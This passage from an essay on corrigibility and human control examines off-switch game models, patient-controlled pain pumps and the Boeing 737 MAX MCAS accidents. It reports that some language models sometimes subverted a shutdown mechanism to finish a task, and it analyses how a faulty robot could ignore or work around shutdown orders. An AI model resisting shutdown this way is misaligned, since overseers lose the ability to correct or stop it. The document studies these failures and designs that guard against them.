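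Irrelevant features in the robot's model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward models with too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order (the first ten, in their simulation) and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying.

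Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that a robot can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a bug makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same, and it always performs the bad one. It will rate its predictions of the human's orders as perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore that order indefinitely.

Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but both values are better than the safe action and better than shutting down, which is worth 0, so it would disobey a shutdown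 order whatever it learned about θ. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. That lowers her average result by 2.5, which is more than she can make up however well she plays.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may find a way around the situations in which the order works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this, because a sound robot would then shut itself down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit. Carey therefore wants the robot to have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest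 of the program is wrong, and to have no incentive to remove it.

Neth adds that the robot in the theorem maximizes average value, but designers might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do. Such a robot can have good reason to avoid information that might mislead it, so it might decide not to ask.

### What the robot knows and the person does not

The human in the 2016 game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a robot has code that may delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the robot knows which one of the two the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

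| Her system | Value of running code for 1.0 | Value of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the robot always defers to her, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average result is 1. They do better if the robot asks only about code for version 2.0, which could crash her computer, and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst outcome is then −1. She still says yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. The best robot therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

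The obvious remedy is for the robot to tell her which code it has. She could then allow only the combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot which can pass on everything it has observed never loses by deferring. However, they found cases in which limited communication made the robot defer less, and others in which giving the human more information had the same effect. Communication would be limited for a machine that takes in far more data than it can explain.

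### Putting the stop command first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon combine Russell's uncertainty with a strict rule about shutdown. They model the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The human sends comparisons between options. The robot estimates her utilities from these comparisons, so its uncertainty comes from the evidence it has seen. It then acts, defers or does nothing. Part of this work first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

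Benavoli and colleagues' results agree with those of 2016. If the human sometimes misjudges options of similar value, the robot will defer only if it tracks its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only approximately. They also show that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare may choose differently at different times. The robot will mistake this for poor judgment, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

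For shutdown itself, they cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose that a robot first compare its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and consider the task only to break ties, so that no success at the task could outweigh the instruction. If the human says "shut down", the robot would take that to be what she prefers, without trying to infer whether she is right.

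Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five values in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. This design does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. The weights on the values are far enough apart that no gain at the task can make up for a failure to defer. If the robot in the hotel example scored 100 points for deferring and lost 100 for booking on its own, a hotel worth at most 60 could never make skipping the question the higher-scoring choice, however often the traveler made mistakes.

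This robot would defer to the toddler too. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept correction without being beneficial, or the reverse. In the hotel example, deferring does more harm than good if the traveler is wrong more than about 69 percent of the time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops the robot whenever acting would be worse than shutting down, given what she knows, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. A toddler does not meet the first condition, and shutting down a car in fast traffic may not meet the second. The robot would also have to ask before every action, however disruptive the interruptions were.

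In practice, the robot would have to learn to score itself on the five values, and small errors in those scores would add only a small risk of disobedience. But Nayebi's proof requires the scores to be nearly right in every situation, and a sign error like Carey's would violate that requirement. Existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of a few thousand words, and he lists as future work extending them to agents that use tools for hours.

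## The patient-controlled pain pump and the two dimensions of automation and control

In the off-switch game, either the robot or the human makes the final decision. Engineers have often thought about automation this way, as though a machine can take over a decision only by taking it away from a person. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then tells her, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores her. Russell's hotel-booking robot would be at level 5 or 6 while it deferred to the traveler, and at level 7 or higher once it had learned her preferences.

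Shneiderman objects that a one-dimensional list has no place for a machine that does more and also gives its user more control. He had used the same single scale, from human control to automation, in his own textbook. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The idea has lasted anyway, for example in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars.

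In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman replaces the line with a square, with human control on one axis and automation on the other. He usually aims for the corner where both are high. But an airbag has to inflate before anyone can react, so it belongs where automation is high and control is low. People play the piano or bake for the satisfaction of doing it well, so those activities belong where control is high and automation is low. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either.

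### Four pain pumps

Shneiderman uses one device, the patient-controlled pain pump, to illustrate all four corners of his framework. A patient recovering from surgery presses a button or squeezes a trigger, and the pump gives her a small dose of a painkiller, usually an opioid such as morphine. Duan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Patient‐Controlled Intravenous Analgesia Research From 2014 to April 2026*, call the intravenous version a cornerstone of treating moderate to severe pain after surgery. Too much of an opioid can slow or stop a patient's breathing.

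| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors to choose a safe dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The pump chooses every dose itself |

The drip gives a patient the same amount whether she is in agony or asleep. A pump that chooses every dose can adjust to the time of day, her activity and her vital signs, but Shneiderman points out that its sensors do not measure the pain she feels. A trigger lets her request a dose when she feels pain, but she could then give herself an overdose. The pump therefore needs a *lockout*, a period after each dose when it does not respond to the trigger. Shneiderman says a lockout typically lasts 6 to 10 minutes, with a cap on the total dose over one to four hours.

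His preferred design keeps the trigger and adds machine learning to set the dose for the patient and her illness. The pump also shows her how it works and why it limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records to improve the next model. Control and automation can both be high here because they apply to different decisions: the patient decides when she needs relief, while the machine calculates how much of the drug is safe.

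Cochrane's *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia* (2015) combined 49 randomized trials comparing the trigger with the older practice of asking a nurse for each dose. Patients with a pump rated their pain 9 points lower on a 100-point scale over the first day, and 81 percent were satisfied, compared with 61 percent of the others. Pump patients also used slightly more opioid and were more likely to itch. The reviewers rated this evidence moderate to low in quality. The benefit for pain is small. The larger gain in satisfaction fits Shneiderman's view that people value being in control, although a pump also spares them the wait for a nurse.

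The control center exists too. *From Patient-Controlled Analgesia to Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital in Xi'an, China, that connected its pumps wirelessly to a central computer in 2018. The share of patients with moderate or severe pain fell from 16 percent in the last two months of 2017 to about 1 percent in the first eight months of 2018. These were different patients in different periods, so the wireless system may not account for the whole drop. Wang and colleagues still consider the system incomplete because it has no "brain" to make decisions by itself. They would like a pump that gives the drug before pain begins, but they know of no reliable signal for when to give it.

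### What the user needs to see

A patient can direct a pump like this only if she can tell what it is doing. Shneiderman gives six principles for interfaces to automated devices:

- a consistent interface, so that users can form, express and revise their intentions;
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter;
- quick actions that users can take in small steps and reverse;
- feedback that acknowledges each action;
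- indicators of progress;
- a report when the task is complete.

A good thermostat follows all of them. A resident who feels cold sees the room temperature next to the current setting, so she knows which way to turn the dial. She turns it up two degrees and hears the heating start, or sees a light come on. The temperature reading rises, and the thermostat may indicate when the room reaches the new setting. If she finds it too warm, she turns the dial back. The thermostat then holds the temperature automatically, which gives her better control of the room than switching the heating on and off by hand.

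A pain pump cannot follow the principles as closely as a thermostat, because a patient can't take back a dose of morphine the way she can turn down the heat. The nearest substitute is to give small doses with a lockout between them, so that each dose has time to work before she decides whether she wants another. This makes feedback more important. If she presses the button during the lockout and nothing happens, she needs to know whether she has to wait, the pump has broken down, or she has received a dose that isn't helping.

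### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks a danger zone at the far end of each axis. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about an automatic system that could move the aircraft's nose. He also cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which US investigators warned against adding automation merely "because we can". Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which he thinks designers should regard as their own failures. To prevent such mistakes, some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and some trains won't let the driver take a curve too fast. A jet's reverse thrust engages only when a landing-gear gauge shows that the plane is on the ground.

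By this standard, a pump without a lockout gives the patient too much control, and a pump without a trigger is too automated because it gets no information about how much pain she is in. Other cases are harder. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, asks whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. Such a car would save many lives, but it would slow down a parent taking an injured child to the hospital. He leaves the question to the designer's judgment. A car built on Russell's plan might use the destination and the driver's behavior as evidence of an emergency and let the parent speed. But a teenager might then be able to speed by entering a hospital as the destination.

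### The pump as an assistance game

The pain pump could use evidence in the same way. The following example uses invented numbers, and no hospital uses this design. The patient's pain is either severe or mild, and only she can feel which, so her pain corresponds to θ in the paperclip game. The pump initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to severe pain. In each ten-minute interval, she presses the button with probability 0.9 if her pain is severe and 0.3 if it is mild.

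After one press, the pump compares 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for severe pain with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for mild pain. The estimated probability of severe pain rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.48, or about 0.56. A press in the next interval raises it to 0.79, and a third raises it to 0.92. Not pressing is also evidence, so if she lets the first interval pass without a press, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.06.

Whether the pump should give a dose depends on how much the dose is worth to the patient. Suppose it is worth 10 to a patient in severe pain and −5 to one in mild pain, who gets the nausea and the risk with little relief. The pump should then give a dose when its estimated probability of severe pain is above one third. It gives no dose before the first press and one after it, as an ordinary trigger pump would.

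Now suppose the patient has sleep apnea, which makes opioids more dangerous for her, and an unnecessary dose is worth −15. The pump should now wait until its belief that the pain is severe is above 0.6, which takes two presses. After the first press, giving the dose is worth about −0.9 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. The pump could also call a nurse. If the nurse could tell how bad the pain was and would give the drug only for severe pain, calling would be worth 0.56 × 10, or about 5.6, minus the harm from the delay. The pump should call unless that harm would be very large.

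But the patient may notice that her first press never works and start pressing in two consecutive intervals whenever she would previously have pressed in one. The second press then adds no information because, as in the office with the paperclips, the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy. A pump that modeled this change would keep its belief at 0.56 and still withhold the dose after the second press. A pump that didn't would raise its belief to 0.79 and give her a dose that the evidence didn't support.

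Patients also differ in how readily they press. *Ethnicity and OPRM variant independently predict pain perception and patient-controlled analgesia usage* found that pump use after surgery varied with ethnicity and with a gene variant. The study also excluded a patient who had misunderstood how to use the pump. Suppose a stoical patient presses with probability 0.5 in severe pain and 0.1 in mild pain. If she does not press during the first interval, the probability that her pain is severe is 0.19, but a pump with the standard human model would estimate it at 0.06. That pump would be least responsive to patients who rarely complain. A trigger pump would give her no more relief until she pressed, but it would give her a dose the first time she did, regardless of her earlier behavior.

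### Pumps that learn from presses

The idea of treating a button press as evidence is older than either research program. Wang and colleagues credit patient-controlled analgesia to Philip Sechzer, whose 1968 paper was titled "Objective measurements of pain". According to *Patient-controlled analgesia morphine for the management of acute pain*, he studied patients' responses to small doses that a nurse gave on demand, and by 1971 a machine was giving the doses.

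Some modern pumps treat a button press both as a command and as evidence of how much of the drug the patient needs. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Postoperative Pain and Adverse Effects*, tested one on patients after stomach surgery. It delivered drugs near the spinal cord at a background rate, and patients could press for an extra dose at most once every 15 minutes. Each extra dose also raised the background rate by 0.5 milliliters per hour, and two hours without an extra dose lowered it by 0.3. The rate started at 5 and could range from 3 to 7.5.

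In the randomized trial, 36 patients had this pump and 36 had one with a fixed background rate. Between one and six hours after surgery, median pain was 3 out of 10 with the adjusting pump and 4 with the fixed one, and fewer patients with the adjusting pump felt sick. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference in pain at other times or in the total amount of drug used. The reduction in pain was therefore brief, though the pump achieved it with a very simple rule.

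The rule contains a crude model of the patient, in which a press is much stronger evidence than silence. Five doses, which a patient could get in an hour, would raise the rate from its starting point to its maximum, but the rate would take 30 hours without a press to fall from its maximum to its minimum. Silence is hard to interpret, because a patient who isn't pressing may be comfortable, asleep or dangerously sedated.

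An ordinary trigger pump deals with sedation without interpreting anything. *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, a survey of German hospitals, gives the usual argument that a patient who has had too much opioid becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button, so she gets no more. Adding a continuous background infusion of opioid weakens this protection because the drug keeps flowing while she sleeps. The survey lists such infusions among the factors in reported incidents with intravenous pumps.

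### When the machine doubts the patient

A pump can be designed to account for uncertainty about whether a patient who presses the button is in severe pain, and about whether another dose is safe for her. Shneiderman's preferred pump accounts only for the second. It assumes she is in severe pain, limits the dose if the sensors show danger, and shows her the reason. The assistance-game pump may account for both, so it could withhold a dose from a patient who was breathing well because it estimated that she did not need one.

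Sng, Tan and colleagues built a pump close to the one Shneiderman describes and tried it on 19 women after gynecological surgery in Singapore (*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, 2020). Each successful press delivered 1 milligram of morphine. The lockout was initially 7 minutes, and the pump shortened or lengthened it according to the patient's demands. The pump also monitored her oxygen level and heart rate, and paused if either fell too low or the sensors lost the signal. It resumed with a longer lockout if the readings had recovered by the end of the pause, and otherwise sounded an alarm. A critical reading stopped the doses until a doctor or nurse had checked the patient and restarted the pump.

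The pump paused for 14 of the 19 women, typically about five times each, and 10 women had at least one emergency stop. None had a serious breathing problem, and all were satisfied. Sng and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many of the interruptions prevented harm. They acknowledge that faulty sensor readings could cause false alerts. Shneiderman wants users to be able to predict their machines, but a lockout that changes with a patient's oxygen level is harder for her to predict than one that always lasts 7 minutes. Explanations could help, but she would have to follow them while drowsy from morphine.

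A pump needs a maximum dose that no amount of pressing can exceed, however it interprets the presses. A short circuit in the button, a confused patient or a visitor who wants to help can all produce presses that have nothing to do with pain. A trigger pump with no limits would deliver a dose for each one. In the assistance-game pump, each press triples the odds that the pain is severe, so five presses would raise its estimated probability of severe pain to 99 percent, and a faulty button would raise it higher than most real patients could.

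A patient can be in severe pain and close to an overdose at the same time, so even a correct belief about the pain isn't enough to determine how much morphine the patient can take without dangerously slowed breathing. A complete assistance game would include that risk in the value of a dose, but a programmer could still get the value wrong, as in Carey's example of the mistyped sign. A separate limit on the dose protects the patient from such an error, and Carey wants a separate shutdown module for the same reason.

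Real pumps have these limits. In the study of ethnicity and pump use, patients could have 1 milligram of morphine every five minutes but no more than 10 milligrams an hour, so the hourly cap would stop someone who pressed at every opportunity. Hospitals also keep these limits on newer systems. In *Artificial intelligent patient-controlled intravenous analgesia improves the outcomes of older patients*, doctors used pumps with wireless monitoring and set a 10-minute lockout and a maximum of 8 milliliters an hour.

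### Errors that the patient never sees

Many recorded pump errors happen before the patient presses the button. *Impact of a Comprehensive Safety Initiative on Patient-controlled Analgesia Errors* covered 25,198 patients and found 62 errors, about one for every 400 patients. In 21 cases someone had programmed the pump incorrectly, most often by entering the wrong drug concentration. About a third of the errors adversely affected the patient, and one case of badly connected tubing led to respiratory arrest. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a larger study of 82,698 patients, in which 0.19 percent had device-related errors, mostly from misprogramming.

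A dose limit does not necessarily catch such a mistake. If a nurse enters a concentration of 1 milligram per milliliter and the syringe contains 5, a pump with a limit of 10 milligrams an hour will deliver up to 50. The assistance-game pump would have the same problem, since it would also miscalculate the size of each dose. A pump that monitored breathing might detect the effects, which is a good argument for Shneiderman's sensors. Better staff procedures might help prevent the mistake. After the hospital introduced its safety program, the odds of a programming error fell by 95 percent.

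These cases also show that the control axis doesn't specify whose control it measures. A pain pump has several users: the doctor who prescribes the drug, the nurse who programs the pump, the patient who presses the button and the staff in the control center. If the staff remotely stop a pump while the patient is pressing for more, a human is in control, but not the patient. Shneiderman's preferred pump gives both the patient and the staff more power, and a single score for human control cannot show what happens when they disagree.

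### Placing a device on the square

Researchers who use the square do not always agree on where a technology belongs or whether a corner should be avoided. Shneiderman cites spell checking as automation carefully designed to preserve the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that calls his framework revolutionary, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both automation and control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high automation with low control as a problem to avoid, such as a diagnostic system that no doctor can override. Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers in that corner and approves of them, provided their makers test and monitor them very carefully.

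These disagreements are hard to settle without the objective measures of control that Shneiderman wants researchers to develop for particular tasks. A simple measure for the pump would be the share of button presses that produce a dose. But a pump with no lockout would then score highest, and a pump that blocked a fatal dose would score lower for doing so. A better measure would have to count whether patients got the relief they wanted without being harmed, but it would then measure the pump's performance as much as the patient's control.

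The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of Shneiderman's book avoids some of this difficulty by describing his goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. On that reading, a designer protects control first and then automates as much as possible, without having to trade one for the other. She still needs to know when more automation starts to reduce supervision.

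In his 2022 essay, Shneiderman divides control more finely. People and machines can control different features of a task and act over different periods. On an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond and pilots fly the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers schedule maintenance from week to week. A pain pump could work similarly, with the machine timing the lockout, the patient requesting doses and a nurse revising the limits each day. He adds that the right division changes as devices improve. Drivers came to accept automatic transmissions once the transmissions shifted gears better than most people did.

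This answers the claim that every gain for the machine is a loss for the person. But it also makes a single score for control harder to defend, because someone would have to decide how to weigh an hour of control against a minute of it. Dividing the task also leaves some conflicts in place. When a patient requests a dose of morphine and the pump withholds it, the request conflicts with the pump's limit, and only one can take effect.

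The corner where automation and human control are both high includes cameras, elevators and thermostats. Their tasks are well understood, and mistakes are usually minor or easy to prevent. For complex tasks that people understand poorly, Shneiderman describes the same corner as the research frontier. In 2020 he judged that self-driving cars had high automation but inadequate human control, and said they could have enough of both by 2040. Experiments with robot arms have since tested whether control and automation can rise together. The Singapore pump was highly automated, but its human control could be classed as high or low. Patients started every dose and liked the result, but for more than half of them the machine at some point stopped responding until staff intervened.

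## The Boeing 737 MAX and the organizations around a machine

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both accidents the pilots pressed switches to raise the nose, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed it down again.

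### One sensor and a five-second pause

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX tended to pitch up at high angles, so Boeing added MCAS, which lowered the nose by turning the *horizontal stabilizer*, the small wing at the tail. Indonesia's transport safety agency, KNKT, describes the original design in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle passed a threshold.

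Pilots had two ways to oppose it, and Boeing had removed a third:

- Electric trim switches on the control wheel moved the stabilizer and interrupted MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again.
- Two cutout switches beside the thrust levers could each cut power to the stabilizer's motor. This stopped MCAS but also the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel.
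- Pulling back on the control column normally stops a 737's stabilizer from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose even as a pilot pulled back.

Boeing designed the five-second restart assuming that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral. If they stopped short, the next activation began with the nose already trimmed too low.

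### Three crews with the same switches

The day before the first crash, an engineer in Denpasar fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished left sensor. It read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. Just after takeoff on that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. The captain compared the displays, concluded that his own was wrong and gave the first officer control. He then confirmed his conclusion by checking both displays against a standby instrument. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving.

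After three bouts of automatic trimming, the captain treated the problem as a *runaway stabilizer*, a failure for which pilots memorize a procedure, and used the cutout switches. When he restored the power, the nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, credits the off-duty pilot with recognizing the problem and telling the others what to do, but in KNKT's account the captain made the diagnosis.

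The next morning's crew, on flight 610, never used the cutout switches. For more than five minutes, the captain answered each MCAS activation with his trim switch and kept the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. During this time, the first officer read out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which matched the warnings on the displays but not the moving stabilizer. Then the captain handed control to the first officer. In the last minute of the recording, the automatic trim ran nose-down for about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer could not hold the nose up even when pulling with 93 pounds of force.

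The crew of flight 302 did use the cutout switches, according to the Ethiopian investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022). Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS first acted at 5:40:00. Thirty-eight seconds later, after the first officer had twice suggested using the switches, the crew used them to cut the power. MCAS issued another command five seconds after that, but the stabilizer did not move.

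But the stabilizer had stopped at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS acted. The pilots had to pull with an average of 94 pounds of force to keep the nose up. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed. At higher speeds the air presses harder on the tail, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. After two and a half minutes, the crew restored electrical power to the trim and briefly trimmed nose-up twice. MCAS then activated for the last time, and the recording ended 23 seconds later.

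Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes EAIB's finding that the probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands in response to a false sensor reading. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, objects that Boeing had sent every operator information about MCAS four months earlier and that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. However, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had required airlines to give pilots written instructions, not formal training. The NTSB has a point about the speed, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But the crew carried out the central instruction within 38 seconds, while the stall warning was shaking the captain's column and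 his displays showed false speeds.

A stop control helps only if people know about it, understand that the situation calls for it and have time to use it. The crew of flight 610 had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but their stabilizer stopped whenever the captain pressed his switch and started moving again a few seconds later. The crew of flight 302 found the right control and it worked, but by then stopping MCAS was not enough to make the aircraft safe. In the off-switch game, switching off is worth 0 however long the robot has been running, whereas on flight 302 stopping MCAS was worth less each time it pushed the nose down. The switch also cut off the motor that the pilots needed to move the stabilizer back.

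### What Boeing expected of pilots

Shneiderman writes that the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* supports his point about training, reporting that the pilots of flight 610 had never learned how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. But his account of what the designers believed is too simple. According to KNKT, Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and its engineers expected the pilots to notice the movement and trim against it.

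They tested this in a simulator in 2012 by moving the stabilizer as a faulty MCAS would. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing did not test repeated activations, and that it followed federal guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. In 2016, Boeing increased the maximum MCAS could move the stabilizer from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees but left the system's hazard rating unchanged.

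So Boeing was relying on human control to make the automation safe, with pilots as the backup for a system that most of them had never heard of. This is a stronger version of Shneiderman's criticism than the claim that the designers thought nothing could go wrong, because it explains why hiding the system was dangerous even on Boeing's own assumptions.

### Three levels of governance

Shneiderman argues that safe automation depends on the organizations around a machine as well as its interface. He wants sound technical practices in the teams that build it, a culture of safety in the companies that manage it, and independent oversight. Each would address a different part of what went wrong with the MAX.

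His technical practices include tests against accepted benchmarks and *audit trails*, records that let investigators reconstruct failures and near misses. Aircraft have excellent audit trails in their flight recorders, which investigators used to time the trim commands to the second. The maintenance records were much worse. The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended equipment for testing the replacement sensor and used an alternative method, but did not record the results. He later gave investigators photographs of a test, but they showed a different aircraft.

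In Shneiderman's scheme, managers should show commitment to safety, invite employees to report problems, and have internal boards review failures and near misses. The flight to Jakarta was a near miss. Its captain logged the disagreeing displays and a warning light, but not the shaking control column, the runaway stabilizer or his use of the cutout switches. Engineers therefore cleaned an electrical connector and flushed part of the airspeed system, and the aircraft took off again less than seven and a half hours after landing. The next crew never diagnosed the problem, and a fuller report could have given them the diagnosis.

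The MAX's software was supposed to alert pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots got no such alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose staff reviewed an estimated 600,000 pages of records, treats this as part of a "culture of omission" at Boeing, and also blames production pressure and a lack of openness among managers. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the certification had complied with the rules.

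Independent oversight, the outermost level, includes government regulators, professional bodies that set standards, organizations that certify products, auditors, and insurers that compensate people for failures. The MAX had passed through much of this system. The FAA certified it in 2017, but since 2009 the agency had authorized Boeing to do some certification work on its behalf. A 2011 government audit, which KNKT quotes, found that such delegates had made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new aircraft. The House committee calls the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and says the agency had come to serve the company it regulated.

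This is awkward for Shneiderman, because aviation is one of his models for governing AI. A company can have test procedures, reporting channels and a regulator and still miss a dangerous design if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about pilots. Public investigations did identify that assumption and force changes to the aircraft, but they were too slow to save the passengers of flight 302, who died while the first crash was still under investigation.

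### Wrong about the aircraft, not about the pilots' goal

Russell's principles suggest another criticism of MCAS, though this analysis is not his own. MCAS treated a pilot's trim command as an interruption that expired after five seconds. It did not use the command as evidence that something was wrong, even the twentieth time a pilot gave it. A machine that did so could have tried to determine why trained pilots kept opposing it.

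As an example with invented numbers, suppose that when the reading is high, the software puts the probability of a faulty sensor at 0.01. Pilots press the trim switch to counter the software nine times in ten if the sensor is wrong and one time in ten if it is right. Each press then multiplies the odds of a fault by nine, so the probability rises to 0.08 after one press, 0.45 after two and 0.88 after three. In practice, later presses would be weaker evidence, since a pilot who has misread the situation once is likely to repeat the mistake. Pilots do make mistakes near a stall, and the training records of both Lion Air pilots note trouble with stall exercises, so the software could not simply treat a pilot's pulling up as correct.

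This calculation infers something about the sensor, whereas Russell's machine is chiefly uncertain about what people want. A machine makes an *error about goals* if it pursues the wrong outcome, such as a fast trip for a passenger who is afraid of speeding. It makes an *error about facts* if it is wrong about the world, so its actions don't produce the outcome it is pursuing. MCAS made an error about facts. It was meant to keep the aircraft from pitching up too far, and the pilots had no objection to that goal.

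Uncertainty about preferences would not reliably have corrected this error. In the 2016 assistance game, the robot observes the true state of the world, and only the human's reward parameter, θ, is hidden. A machine built strictly on that model would have treated the sensor reading as the true angle. If it inferred from the presses that the pilots wanted to fly close to a stall, it might have given way and saved the aircraft, though its inference would have been wrong. If it inferred that they were making a mistake, it would have kept pushing the nose down, much as the autonomous car ignores the toddler.

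The broader idea of deferring under uncertainty fits this case better. In the off-switch theorem, the robot defers because it is unsure whether its action is good, and that uncertainty can come from an unreliable sensor as well as from unclear human preferences. But the theorem also assumes that the human knows whether the action is good. The pilots could see two sets of displays and feel the aircraft move, but they did not know which system was moving the stabilizer. An assistance game for aircraft would have to treat both the pilots and the automation as uncertain about the state of the world, as Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game does for the human and the robot.

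The two sensors also provided much better evidence than the pilots' behavior, since on both accident flights they already disagreed before MCAS first acted. Shneiderman recommends *range checks*, which reject impossible inputs before software acts on them. A range check could have caught the reading of 74.5 degrees on flight 302. It might have missed the error on flight 610, where at one point the left sensor showed 18 degrees and the right one −3. Neither reading is absurd by itself, so the software would have had to compare them to detect the error.

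### How MCAS works now

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, provided that airlines installed new software and gave pilots simulator training that covered MCAS. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can now move the stabilizer only so far that pilots can still keep control with the column alone. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert on every aircraft.

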